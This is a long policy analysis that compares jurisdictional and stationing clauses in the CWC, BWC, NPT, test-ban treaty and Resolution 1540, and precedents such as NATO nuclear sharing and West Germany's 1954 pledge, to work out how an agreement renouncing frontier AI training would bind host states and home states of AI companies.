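A state must make a rule to "prohibit" an activity and take steps to enforce that rule to "prevent" it. A state that outlawed private weapons work but never inspected a laboratory could fail in its duty to prevent. If an AI agreement used the same words, a renouncing state would not satisfy it by banning frontier training in a statute while ignoring a large cluster on its territory.

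Article IV is less clear about companies and citizens abroad. "Under its jurisdiction" could mean only places that the state governs, or it could also include people and companies that the state has power to regulate. The broader reading would cover a state's companies working overseas, because nationality is a basis for prescriptive jurisdiction. The narrower reading fits better with the surrounding references to territory and control, but the text does not rule out the broader one.

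The convention's members have tried to fill the gap without amending the text. Their 2011 review conference called on states to apply their measures to actions anywhere by people or companies of their nationality, if their constitutions and international law allowed it. This goes further than Article IV, but a state could decline on constitutional grounds, so the call is better evidence of what members wanted than of a firm obligation.

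### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997, explicitly addresses nationality. Its Article VII sets out the duty in three parts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty's inspections, publishes the text as *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

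Article VII(1)(a) of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to prohibit natural and legal persons on its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction "as recognized by international ...", from doing anything the treaty forbids a state to do. The state must back this prohibition with criminal law. The prohibition covers foreign-owned chemical companies in the same way as domestic ones.

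Article VII(1)(b) covers any place a state controls, such as occupied territory, whether or not the state has a legal right to govern it. The state must "not permit" any forbidden activity there, but this part does not expressly require it to enact criminal law. This omission was probably deliberate, since legislating for occupied land can look like a claim to own it.

The chemical treaty's "not permit" sounds weaker than the biological treaty's "prevent", and could be read as a duty merely to withhold permission. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that it requires states to be active and is just as strict as "prevent". The wording counts against this, because the drafters knew the earlier treaty and chose a different verb. Still, a government that knew of a weapons plant under its control and did nothing would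 have trouble denying that it had permitted the plant. The two readings differ mainly over plants that the government did not know about but could have found. The illustrative AI treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* also uses "permit", so its drafters would face the same question about an undeclared cluster.

Article VII(1)(c) also requires a state to extend its criminal law to forbidden activities "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality", in conformity with international law. The state must therefore make it a crime for its citizens to make nerve agent in another country. This does not allow the state to arrest them abroad, so Article VII requires members to give one another legal assistance. An early OPCW paper on penal law presents these two duties together as an opportunity for cooperation between states.

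Companies appear in the territorial part of Article VII but not in the nationality part, Article VII(1)(c). One explanation is that the nationality part covers only criminal law, and many legal systems in the early 1990s did not allow criminal charges against companies. Another is that a company's nationality may be less clear than a person's, as *Barcelona Traction* had shown. Copying this difference into an AI agreement would have an odd result. If Britain renounced frontier training, it would have to make it a crime for a British engineer to take part in a frontier run at Google's headquarters in California, but it would have no express duty to forbid DeepMind Technologies, a British company, to carry out the run there.

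### How the ban on assistance narrows the gap

Article I of the CWC makes this omission less serious. The article, reproduced in *CWC Text Excerpts* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, forbids a state "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. "Anyone" includes another state, a private company or an armed group, whether or not it has any connection to a treaty member, so the CWC avoids the NPT dispute.

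The ban on assistance applies first to the government. A state could not lend its company money to build a chemical weapons plant overseas, or knowingly approve the export of equipment for one. A state that merely fails to regulate a company is less clearly assisting it. The ban covers assistance "in any way", but assistance usually means doing something. And if inaction counted, the drafters would have had much less need to tell states to extend their criminal law to citizens abroad.

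Under Article VII(1)(a), states must also prohibit everyone on their territory from doing what a state may not do, including assisting a weapons program. A company's directors therefore may not approve, finance or supply a forbidden plant in another country from their headquarters, because their assistance takes place at home. *VERTIC's National Implementation Measures*, guidance from a London-based organization that helps governments draft such laws, accordingly advises states to punish assistance, encouragement and inducement as well as weapons production.

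For most companies this is nearly as good as an express duty. A firm that rents a cluster in the Gulf and starts its training run from an office in the renouncing state would be covered through the people in that office. The gap remains for a company that is incorporated in the renouncing state but has its managers, money and staff elsewhere, and for a foreign subsidiary that acts without its parent's help. If the people involved are foreigners, Article VII(1)(c) does not cover them either.

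The CWC applies only its prohibition to a state's citizens anywhere in the world. Its requirements that ordinary chemical plants declare certain chemicals and accept inspections cover facilities on a state's territory or in other places under its jurisdiction or control. Article IV also uses location, requiring a state to seek the removal of another country's chemical weapons from its soil. An AI agreement could divide duties the same way, with the host state reporting smaller training runs and every home state banning its citizens from frontier ones.

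### The test-ban treaty and Resolution 1540

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, repeats most of this scheme. Under Article III, each state must prohibit people and companies from carrying out a nuclear explosion on its territory, elsewhere under its jurisdiction as recognized by international law, or anywhere under its control. It must also prohibit individuals who hold its nationality from doing so anywhere.

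Unlike the CWC, Article III of the test-ban treaty requires a prohibition without mentioning criminal law, so a state could use licensing rules or civil fines. Yet the clause on conduct abroad leaves out companies, so the difficulty of prosecuting a company cannot fully explain the omission. The negotiators may have reused the CWC's wording because governments had accepted it three years earlier. Treaties are often written this way, which is a reason to word the first AI agreement carefully, since later ones may copy it.

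The treaty's ban on helping others is also worded differently from the CWC's. A state must refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" a nuclear explosion. If a supplier knew that its ordinary computers were meant for a distant test program, providing them would probably count as assistance under the CWC's wording, but it might not count as participation under this treaty.

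UN Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, including states that have refused to join the weapons treaties. The Council adopted it in April 2004, soon after a network led by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was exposed. The network had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and used a workshop in Malaysia and traders in Dubai. Much of the work was private and crossed several borders, and the NPT was poorly suited to preventing it because the treaty consists of promises between governments.

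The resolution requires states to adopt and enforce effective laws against any "non-State actor" that makes, acquires, transports or uses nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and those laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing. The term clearly covers companies, but the resolution does not specify whether a state's laws must apply to its citizens or companies abroad. A state could plausibly comply by passing a law that applies only within its territory, but a government that knowingly let its own company supply a foreign weapons network would have a weak claim that its laws were effective.

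Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor creates a larger exception, because it covers only people and entities that are not acting under the lawful authority of a state. A private contractor in a government's official program might therefore fall outside it. The same exception could be very large for AI. A developer working in Abu Dhabi with the host government's approval might be acting under lawful authority. A rule copied from Resolution 1540 would then not cover the project, even if it was the kind that a renouncing state had promised to keep its companies out of.

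### How many states have extended their law abroad

A duty to legislate works only if parliaments pass the laws. According to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 132 of the CWC's 193 members had reported extending their criminal law to citizens abroad by 31 July 2025, and another nine had done so in part. The other 52 states, or 27%, had reported no extension 28 years after the treaty entered into force.

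Progress has been slow. OPCW (2012) counted 116 states in July 2012, and the number was 122 in 2013. Over the next 12 years it rose by ten, or by as many as 19 if the 2013 count included states with partial coverage. The number of states with a full legal definition of chemical weapons rose from 123 to 148 over the same period.

Of the 52, 27 had not reported any implementing legislation by July 2025, according to the OPCW. The other 25 or so had apparently legislated only for conduct on their own territory. Governments seem to accept the territorial part of the duty more readily than the nationality part, or they may simply overlook the nationality part.

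Even 132 may be too high. The figures rest on what governments tell the OPCW, and 57 members did not reply to its 2025 request for an update. When a state does not reply, the OPCW generally leaves its earlier status unchanged. Some governments have also submitted answers that conflicted with their previous ones, partly because of poor record-keeping. The existence of a law also does not show that anyone investigates citizens overseas.

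An AI agreement with a small membership might do better. Many states that have been slow to implement the CWC have little chemical industry and few specialist lawyers, while states with frontier labs would usually be better equipped. But the CWC's record is a good reason to require states to pass the domestic law before their membership takes effect. Otherwise a company could train models abroad for years while its home state prepared a bill.

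### Why the drafters went further in 1993

The 1968 NPT and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention differed mainly in who did the dangerous work they covered. The NPT's negotiators were trying to stop more governments from getting the bomb, which generally took a large national program. Poison gas, by contrast, can come from an ordinary chemical industry, because private companies make and trade its ingredients for many civilian uses. The OPCW explains that national laws are important because the convention covers private chemical businesses as well as government facilities. Inspectors could not enter a company's plant or obtain its production records unless domestic law made the company cooperate.

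That explains the attention to companies at home better than it explains the rule for citizens abroad. The second reason probably comes from the 1980s, when foreign companies helped Iraq and Libya build chemical weapons plants. The role of West German firms in Libya's plant at Rabta became a scandal in 1989. A purely territorial law may not cover an engineer who does the crucial work in the customer's country, and the government there will not prosecute because it ordered the plant.

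Negotiators also had models in the 1979 convention on hostage-taking and the 1984 convention against torture, in which states had already agreed to establish jurisdiction over offences by their own nationals abroad. Those treaties dealt with individual offenders, which may be another reason the CWC's clause covers only natural persons.

Sims describes the CWC's original concern as weapons in the hands of governments, and says fears about terrorists became prominent later. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway came in 1995, two years after the treaty opened for signature. Today the OPCW treats the laws the treaty requires states to pass partly as a defense against terrorism. OPCW (2026), a note by the Director-General, is one of a series of annual reports to the Executive Council on that work.

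Frontier AI resembles the chemical case much more than the nuclear one. Private companies develop it, the equipment has ordinary uses, and skilled people can work for a customer in another country. The big difference is that a chemical company abroad usually needs its own plant or a customer with one, while an AI company can rent what it needs. Omitting companies from the nationality clause left a fairly small gap in 1993, but it would leave a much larger one in an agreement on AI training.

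### The wording side by side

The table compares the express duties. Where an entry is "Not express," a state might still have a duty under a broad reading of "jurisdiction" or through a ban on assistance.

| Instrument | Territory | Other places under jurisdiction or control | Citizens abroad | Companies abroad | Assistance to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Articles I–III | Government renounces weapons; peaceful nuclear material under safeguards | Same safeguards | Not express | Not express | Nuclear-weapon states may not help others get the bomb; no matching ban for non-nuclear states |
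| INFCIRC/153 | All peaceful nuclear material under safeguards | Same, including control anywhere | Not express | Not express | No general ban; state reports exports |
| Additional Protocol, Article 2 | Declare state-backed research; reasonable effort for sensitive private research | Declare state-backed research anywhere | Only state-backed research | Only state-backed research | No ban; state reports exports of listed equipment |
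| Biological Weapons Convention, Articles III–IV | Prohibit and prevent | Prohibit and prevent | Not express | Not express | No help to states, groups of states or international organizations |
| CWC, Articles I and VII | Prohibit people and companies, with criminal penalties | Same where jurisdiction is recognized; "not permit" where the state has control | Extend criminal law | Not express | No help to anyone |
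| Test-ban treaty, Articles I and III (not in force) | Prohibit people and companies | Prohibit people and companies | Prohibit | Not express | No causing, encouraging or participating |
| Resolution 1540 | Effective laws against non-state actors | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No support for non-state actors seeking weapons; laws must cover accomplices and financing |

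## Must a renouncing state stop foreign firms training on its soil?

Whether a renouncing state must stop foreign firms training on its soil may be hard to settle, even though weapons treaties mostly place their firmest duties on the state where an activity happens. Germany and Italy renounced nuclear weapons but still have American ones on their soil, and NATO, to which both belong, regards this as consistent with their promise.

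Suppose Britain and the UAE renounce frontier training and the United States does not. Google DeepMind's staff in London would still help design American models, and OpenAI might train one on the American-run cluster in Abu Dhabi. The precedent the drafters copy would determine whether the British and Emirati governments had to intervene.

### American bombs in states that renounced them

The United States stations nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye, according to Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*. All five are non-nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so Article II forbids them to receive the transfer of nuclear weapons "or of control over such weapons", directly or indirectly. NATO (2024) argues that hosting the bombs involves no transfer, because the United States "retains full custody and control" of them.

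West Germany took this position furthest. *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence* (Badalassi and Gloriant) describes the NPT as making West Germany's renunciation of the bomb permanent. In return, the country gained American protection and hosted American weapons that grew in number and power, with only a marginal role in their command.

Many NPT members object that moving a bomb to another country is a transfer, whoever guards it, and that allies who train with the bombs and help plan their use have some control over them. They also point out that NATO policy allows the host countries' own forces to deliver the weapons in wartime. The United States answers that the NPT does not apply in war. Hood rejects this, partly because Article X lets a state leave the treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A state would hardly need that right if war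 suspended the treaty anyway.

The objection to peacetime stationing is harder to judge. "Transfer" can mean moving something to another place or handing over possession of it, and Hood concludes that neither the text nor the negotiating record settles which meaning applies. NATO says that all the treaty's members long accepted NATO's arrangements, including Russia until 2015. (Alberque (2017) dates Russia's accusation to 27 April of that year.) But according to an American briefing paper of March 1967, held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the Soviets understood the American interpretation but would not endorse it publicly. Their public silence is fairly weak evidence that every member agreed. Russia has since used NATO's argument to defend stationing its own weapons in Belarus, where they began arriving in 2023.

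If an AI agreement followed the NATO reading of the NPT, neither the UAE nor Britain would have to do anything. The UAE could say that the American companies start the training run and keep the weights, so it has acquired no frontier model. Britain could say the same of Google. Google's engineers in London would be in roughly the position of German aircrews who train with American nuclear bombs, an activity that the United States says the NPT does not address.

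The precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because it concerns finished weapons, and training a model is closer to manufacturing a bomb. Nobody has tested whether a non-nuclear-weapon state could let the United States build bombs in a factory on its soil. Article II forbids the state "to manufacture" them but leaves open whether it may rent out the factory. Most people would probably find that much harder to justify than storing finished bombs in a guarded vault at an airbase.

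The answer also depends on the purpose of the agreement. The NPT is meant to limit how many governments control nuclear weapons, and keeping an American bomb in Italy doesn't increase that number. If states renounced frontier AI for the same reason, a rule based on who controls the model would make some sense. If they thought the training itself was dangerous, it would be odd to allow a run because a foreigner owned the result.

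### Bans on stationing, whoever is in control

Several other treaties close the gap that NATO relies on. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, requires its members to "prohibit and prevent in their respective territories" the storage, installation or deployment of nuclear weapons. It also bans "any form of possession" by the members themselves, by anyone on their behalf "or in any other way". The 1985 Treaty of Rarotonga, which covers the South Pacific, requires each member to "prevent in its territory the stationing of any nuclear explosive device". Neither treaty makes an exception for nuclear weapons that stay under foreign guard.

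The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which is open to every state, forbids members to allow "any stationing, installation or deployment" of nuclear weapons "in its territory or at any place under its jurisdiction or control". A state that joins while hosting weapons "owned, possessed or controlled by another State" must ensure their prompt removal. At their first meeting, in 2022, the members set a 90-day deadline for that removal.

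Germany is subject to both approaches. The 1990 treaty on its reunification bars anyone from stationing nuclear weapons in the former East Germany, so the United States could not lawfully move its bombs from Büchel, in the west of the country, to an airbase in Saxony, even though it would control them in either place.

Small differences in wording would determine whether an AI agreement covered foreign firms. The 1995 Bangkok Treaty, which covers Southeast Asia, forbids each member to allow "any other State" to make or station nuclear weapons on its territory. A copy of that clause would not cover OpenAI, because OpenAI is not a state. The Rarotonga wording applies to the device, whoever owns it. An agreement that similarly required each member to prevent frontier training in its territory would apply to the Abu Dhabi cluster whether OpenAI, G42 or the American government was using it.

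The same wording would do little about DeepMind's London office, because stationing depends on where an object is, and the chips are probably in America. Two other provisions of the 2017 treaty could fill this gap. One forbids members to assist anyone in a prohibited activity, and the other requires each member to suppress prohibited activity "undertaken by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction or control". An AI agreement with equivalents of both would oblige Britain to stop an engineer in London from designing or launching a training run in Iowa.

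It is unclear what else counts as assistance. An engineer who restarts a failed run is surely assisting it, while a researcher who publishes a general method that Google later uses probably is not. Most work in a large lab falls between these, so the drafters have good reason to list the jobs they mean to cover.

Stationing bans also have limits. The Rarotonga treaty lets each member decide whether foreign ships and aircraft may visit, even if they might be carrying nuclear weapons. Australia continued to admit American warships. New Zealand had already turned one away in February 1985, and in 1986 the United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under their alliance. An AI agreement would need rules for similar marginal cases, such as a foreign developer that uses a local cluster only to run a finished model.

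The states that have accepted a stationing ban mostly had no foreign weapons to remove. None of the five NATO hosts has joined the 2017 treaty, and NATO declared in 2018 that the treaty was "inconsistent with the Alliance's nuclear deterrence policy", according to NTI's *Nuclear Disarmament NATO*. The existing bans show that drafters can write a clear rule, but they are poor evidence that a government with a large foreign cluster would sign one.

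### Foreign-run nuclear plants

Civil nuclear plants resemble data centers more closely than bombs do, because foreign companies build and run them for profit and the host usually wants the investment. The UAE made a promise resembling a renunciation in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. It undertook not to possess "sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory" or engage there in activities "for, or relating to," enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel, either of which can produce material for a bomb.

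Americans call this the gold standard. Of the 26 nuclear cooperation agreements the United States has in place, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet it, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026).

Read literally, the Emirati promise covers what the UAE itself possesses and does, so it might not cover a foreign company that enriched uranium there on its own account. A 2009 Emirati decree closes that gap by forbidding anyone to develop, build or operate an enrichment plant in the country. The promise does not cover enrichment abroad, and the UAE depends on enriched uranium bought from foreign suppliers to fuel its reactors at Barakah.

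An AI pledge in the same form, with a matching domestic law, would stop frontier training at the Abu Dhabi cluster but let Emirati ministries use models that OpenAI trained in Texas. In London it would cover more than a stationing ban would, because designing a training run is plainly an activity "relating to" training even when the chips are abroad.

Saudi Arabia has refused to make the promise the UAE made. It signed its own nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in July 2026, and the Trump administration sent the text to Congress on 24 August. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, predicted that the agreement would enter into force later that month. The White House still insists that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized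 Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition.

The agreement leaves open whether enrichment will take place in Saudi Arabia. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that favors stricter limits, both governments would have to agree in writing after a two-year joint study. Enrichment could not exceed 5% at first, a level suitable for reactor fuel, but a further study could raise the limit to 20%. Menton points out that the public text does not oblige the United States to supply the technology.

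Press reports suggest that if a plant goes ahead, the United States would build and operate it as a "black box", so Saudi staff could not examine the centrifuges. Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, regards the legal barrier as firm. The agreement prohibits the transfer of restricted data, which under American law includes how to produce bomb material, so American companies could not lawfully explain to the Saudis how the plant worked. Nephew adds that Washington has an effective veto over Saudi projects because the agreement requires American consent throughout.

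The Arms Control Association doubts that a black box would protect the technology inside. Details could leak during the joint study or through the Saudi nuclear regulator, which may need information about the plant. Saudi Arabia might also seize the building if relations with the United States broke down. Two confidential side letters may cover some of these risks, but outsiders cannot check.

A black-box enrichment plant would be the civil version of NATO's argument, with the facility on one state's territory and the technology under another's control. Stargate UAE, as announced, is already close to this arrangement. But seizure would be a bigger worry with AI, because a government that took over an enrichment plant would still have to learn to run and repair it, while one that copied a model's weights could use them on any suitable cluster.

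The Saudi plan also shows that a host can owe duties for a facility it isn't allowed to understand. Saudi Arabia would have to declare the plant to the IAEA, and preparing that declaration is one way the Arms Control Association thinks secrets could leak. The UAE might find the equivalent task easier, because it could report how many chips were in a building, how much power they used and how long the largest jobs ran without seeing the code or the weights. Those figures would not always distinguish a training run from a busy week of serving customers, so inspectors would also need the operator's records.

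Türkiye already has safeguards duties for a foreign-owned nuclear plant. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, is building four reactors at Akkuyu and will own and operate them. The project company is incorporated in Türkiye, but a 2010 agreement between the two governments requires its Russian shareholders to keep a majority. Under its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, Türkiye must account for the Russian fuel after it arrives and must admit inspectors. Türkiye can meet these duties because the plant needs a license from the Turkish regulator, which can demand the operator's records.

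Türkiye must therefore fully declare what happens at Akkuyu but need not stop it. Under the same rule, the UAE would have to report the American-run cluster but could let the training continue. Britain would have little to report from DeepMind, which owns almost no computers, unless the agreement also required states to declare research.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for foreign facilities

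The most detailed rules on foreign facilities are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Paragraphs 19 to 21 of Part II set out who must arrange an inspection when a facility belongs to one state but is located in another. The duty to prohibit chemical weapons work is separate and comes from Article VII of the Convention.

These paragraphs cover "facilities or areas of" another state, such as a military depot, and places under another state's jurisdiction or control. They do not cover every foreign-owned plant. An American-owned chemical plant in Germany, for example, is normally only a plant on German territory, and Germany must arrange its inspection.

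Paragraph 19 applies when both states are Parties to the convention. At a British military depot in Germany, for example, Britain is the inspected state and has the rights and duties that go with the inspection, while Germany must help the inspectors reach the site and do their work. The OPCW must notify both governments at the same time, and the inspectors must have gone through both governments' approval procedures.

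Paragraph 20 covers a Party's facility in a state that has not joined the convention. If the British depot were in Egypt, which has not joined, Britain would have to take "all necessary measures" to ensure that inspections could go ahead and that Egypt accepted the inspectors. Egypt would have no obligation under the convention, so it could refuse. Britain would then have to show that it had taken all necessary measures.

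Paragraph 21 reverses the positions and is the closest to a renouncing state's problem. If Egypt had a depot in Britain, Britain would have to take all the measures that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires of both an inspected state and a host. If it still could not get the inspectors in, it would have to show that it had taken all necessary measures. The convention's definitions exclude a host in this position from the term "inspected State Party", so Britain would have an inspected state's duties without the convention treating the depot as British.

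The host in paragraph 21 must therefore make an effort, but it need not succeed. But it has to prove that effort, which is stricter than ordinary due diligence, where the complaining state usually has to show neglect. A government that had only written to the foreign embassy would have trouble meeting that standard.

Applied to AI, these rules would make Britain responsible for inspections at DeepMind's London office. Alphabet's private ownership does not put the building under American jurisdiction or control in the sense of paragraph 21. Inspectors would find few chips there, because the office's work happens on distant computers. But the Chemical Weapons Convention also lets its inspectors interview any of a facility's staff, with government representatives present, and examine the records they think relevant. Those powers would be more useful at DeepMind's office than a search of the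 machine room, since AI inspectors could ask staff which runs they had launched, where, and on how many chips.

The UAE would likewise be responsible for the Abu Dhabi cluster as long as private companies were using it. If the American government took over part of the campus for its own computing, that part would resemble the depot in paragraph 21, and the UAE would have to show that it had used whatever leverage it had, such as the terms of the lease. If the United States had joined the agreement and the UAE had not, paragraph 20 suggests that Washington would have to obtain Emirati consent to inspections of such a site.

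Extending paragraph 21 to every site that a non-Party's companies run would probably be a mistake, because it would let a host plead that it had tried and failed. A host may be unable to enter a foreign military base without starting a diplomatic crisis or worse, but it has no comparable difficulty with a commercial data center, where it controls the land, the electricity supply and the police.

### The case for making the host stop the training

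A host that exempts foreign firms renounces very little. An exemption would cover any training American companies did at Stargate UAE and at the many other large sites they operate abroad. If the firm's home state has not joined the agreement, no state has a duty to stop the training. The exemption would also leave unused the host's power to send officials into the building, the one power the home state lacks.

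An exemption for foreign firms would also be easy to abuse. A local company that wanted to continue could find a foreign partner to carry out the run, or sell itself to a foreign parent. The results could be arbitrary too. In Britain, a strict exemption would shut down DeepMind Technologies, which is British, but allow Google to continue the same work through a London branch, quite possibly with the same staff.

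Expelling foreign firms, however, would put a very large investment at risk in the UAE, and a ban in London would threaten some of the best-paid jobs in Britain. Foreign investors may also demand compensation. After Germany decided to close its nuclear power plants early, the Swedish state company Vattenfall brought an arbitration claim. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion, including roughly €1.4 billion for Vattenfall. A government that invited a foreign firm to build a cluster and then outlawed its main use could expect similar claims.

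Britain would lose more than the UAE from a ban on frontier training. Most of the announced uses of the Abu Dhabi campus involve running finished models for customers, which the ban would still allow, so the UAE could keep the buildings, the chips and much of the revenue. DeepMind's main purpose is to develop new models. Some of its scientific work would survive, but Alphabet would be unlikely to pay as much for what was left.

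A more serious objection is that a ban may only move the training. The United States already has more than half of the world's hyperscale capacity, so OpenAI could probably train in Texas instead of Abu Dhabi. The UAE would lose the investment, and the world would have just as many frontier models. The world might also know less about those models, because if the United States stayed outside the agreement, a cluster in the Gulf could be one of the few places where international inspectors had a right to examine an American firm's training run.

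This objection seems mostly right for a state that joins early and alone. It weakens as more hosts join, because companies build in the Gulf partly to get power and sites that are scarce elsewhere, and each new member leaves them fewer alternatives. There is no good evidence on how many hosts would have to join to reduce the total amount of training, but the number depends heavily on whether the United States is one of them.

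The objection that training will just move abroad would also count against regulating polluting factories, which can move too. States regulate them anyway, partly because they do not want the danger nearby. A renouncing state that believes frontier training is dangerous has the same reason to keep it off its soil, even if the training then happens elsewhere. That reason is weaker for AI than for a chemical plant, since a dangerous model could do harm far from where it was trained.

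### Prohibiting a run and declaring a cluster

An agreement can impose a duty to prohibit, which requires the host to outlaw frontier training and stop it, or a duty to declare, which requires the host to report what is on its territory and let inspectors check, without imposing both. Much of this argument overlooks that distinction and treats the host's choice as expelling the foreign firm or ignoring it. Nuclear law applies the two duties to different activities. Türkiye must declare a Russian reactor, which is fairly hard to turn to weapons use, while the UAE has banned enrichment, which is much easier to misuse.

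An AI agreement could follow the same division. Hosts would declare every large cluster, regardless of owner or purpose, but prohibit only frontier training. A state that declared foreign frontier runs without prohibiting them would provide useful information, but it would have renounced only its own training.

The duty to prohibit forbidden runs and the duty to declare clusters also need separate consequences. A host whose only obligation is to prohibit has a motive not to look closely, because if it found a forbidden run it would have to shut down a valuable customer. If failing to report the cluster is itself a breach, the host can no longer plead ignorance. And if an operator lies about a run, a host that reported the site honestly and admitted the inspectors has met its duty to declare, and has good evidence that it exercised due diligence in enforcing the prohibition.

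The safeguards agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia lists information that a host might report about a foreign-run site. According to the Arms Control Association, Saudi Arabia has 180 days to give the IAEA a list of the sites where the two countries cooperate and describe the "use, contents and activities" of each building, and it must update this information every year. Inspectors can enter with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site.

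That timetable would have to change for AI. The chips in the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could reach the illustrative limit in about seven hours, so an operator who heard that inspectors were coming could start and finish a run before they arrived. A run a hundred times larger would take about 29 days on the same chips, and a surprise visit would have a fair chance of catching it. For runs near the limit, inspectors would have to rely on tamper-resistant logs and power records, which the host could require as a condition of the operator's license.

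A larger weakness of the Saudi agreement is that its extra inspections apply only at sites where Americans and Saudis work together. The Arms Control Association warns that inspectors may have no right under it to visit an undeclared site elsewhere in the country. AI inspections would have the same gap if a host reported only its well-known foreign campuses. A host should therefore have to declare buildings based on the number and power of the chips inside, and inspectors should be able to ask about buildings missing from its list.

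If Britain declared only a count of chips, it would have almost nothing to declare for DeepMind in London. It would also need to report remote work, including which large training runs people in Britain direct and which data centers they use. DeepMind and Google have that information, and Britain can compel anyone on its territory to hand it over. Checking it is harder because the logs that would confirm it are on computers in another state.

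## Must a renouncing state stop its own firms training abroad?

A renouncing state may forbid its companies to train frontier models abroad, but it is obliged to do so only if the agreement requires it. The best precedent for an agreement without that requirement is West Germany's 1954 promise to give up atomic, biological and chemical weapons only "in its territory". For the next 35 years, other governments repeatedly suspected Germans of doing abroad what their country had renounced at home.

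### A promise that stopped at the border

In October 1954 the Western allies agreed to end their occupation of West Germany and let it join NATO. In return, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that the country would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons. The *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954) records this as an undertaking "not to manufacture in its territory" any of them. West Germany also agreed not to make long-range and guided missiles, larger warships or strategic bombers at home, though its allies could relax those limits by a two-thirds vote.

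On its face, this wording left West Germans free to build a bomb factory in another country, and it did not stop the government buying bombs from abroad. British officials later noticed the gap and found that Adenauer, when he made the offer at a conference in London, had said that West Germany would voluntarily renounce the manufacture of these weapons, without mentioning territory. A working group added the words "in its territory" when it drew up the formal declaration, and it does not seem to have kept a record of its discussions.

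The officials thought the phrase was probably left over from an earlier treaty. The European Defence Community, a plan for a joint army that the French parliament rejected in August 1954, would have restricted weapons production in "strategically exposed areas" close to the Soviet bloc. No other government wanted that label for its land, so Adenauer offered to accept the restriction for West Germany alone. The drafters were used to thinking about places, and because West Germany had no overseas territories, a ban covering only its soil probably seemed complete. The officials doubted that anyone at the conference had seen a loophole.

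Other controls covered part of the gap. The same agreements created the Western European Union, a defense alliance whose Arms Control Agency checked West German forces' weapons stocks, wherever the weapons came from. NATO decided what the forces under its command needed, so West Germany could not arm itself with imported bombs without its allies' consent.

These controls applied to what the West German armed forces held, so they would not have covered a bomb a German company made abroad for someone else. An AI agreement could have the same weakness. If it banned frontier training on a state's soil and restricted which models the state's government could use, a company from that state could still train a model in the Gulf and sell access to customers in other countries.

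Adenauer's spoken offer would have been better than the written one because it would have covered the government's own projects abroad. But like Article II of the NPT, it would not have covered those of private companies.

### The French-Italian-German talks

According to the memoirs of Franz Josef Strauss, then West German defense minister, his French counterpart, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, told him in 1957 that the Germans were free to make the forbidden weapons abroad, and that nothing in the 1954 protocol would prevent it if France offered. Geppert and Löttel (2025), in *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, are cautious about this account but agree that the French interpretation matches the text. Strauss also recalled Adenauer telling him to go ahead, and adding that if there was trouble, the chancellor knew nothing about it.

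On 28 November 1957 the French, Italian and West German defense ministers signed a secret protocol in Rome that envisaged nuclear cooperation along with work on aircraft and missiles. *A Never-Ending Story* (Moretti, 2017), a chapter of *Nuclear Italy* (Bini and Londero, 2017), gives the fullest account. In January 1958 the Italian minister, Paolo Emilio Taviani, told American diplomats that each country planned to have a small stockpile of atomic warheads by 1963. A week later the three ministers suspended the nuclear part. In April they revived it by agreeing to share the cost of a French uranium enrichment plant.

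Italian negotiators then discussed paying about 10 billion lire a year toward the plant. In exchange, Italy would get 60 kilograms of uranium enriched to 95%, which is a little over twice what the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. But Charles de Gaulle had returned to power in France, and on 17 June 1958 his government suspended the nuclear cooperation.

It is hard to tell how close the three governments came to making a bomb together. Taviani's statement and the enrichment deal suggest a serious plan. So does the archive summary of the Italian *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960), which describes the aim as "co-owned nuclear weapons". But that phrase is an archivist's, and the memorandum was written two years after de Gaulle's decision.

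Moretti argues that historians have overestimated the nuclear part of the project. The three countries kept working together on conventional weapons into the early 1970s, and de Gaulle probably only ended a nuclear plan that was already failing. Geppert and Löttel found no sign that Adenauer ever took concrete steps to revise the 1954 promise. Schwarz adds in an earlier study, *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, that the Americans knew about the Franco-German cooperation. The three governments seem to have seriously explored a shared supply of bomb material, without getting near a weapon.

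*Telegram from Jean Chauvel to Christian Pineau* (Chauvel, 1958) reports that in February 1958 the British representative to the Western European Union was asking which weapons the agreement covered and whether the three countries had signed other agreements. In March the three countries' steering committee agreed not to discuss part of the project with their partners in NATO or the Western European Union.

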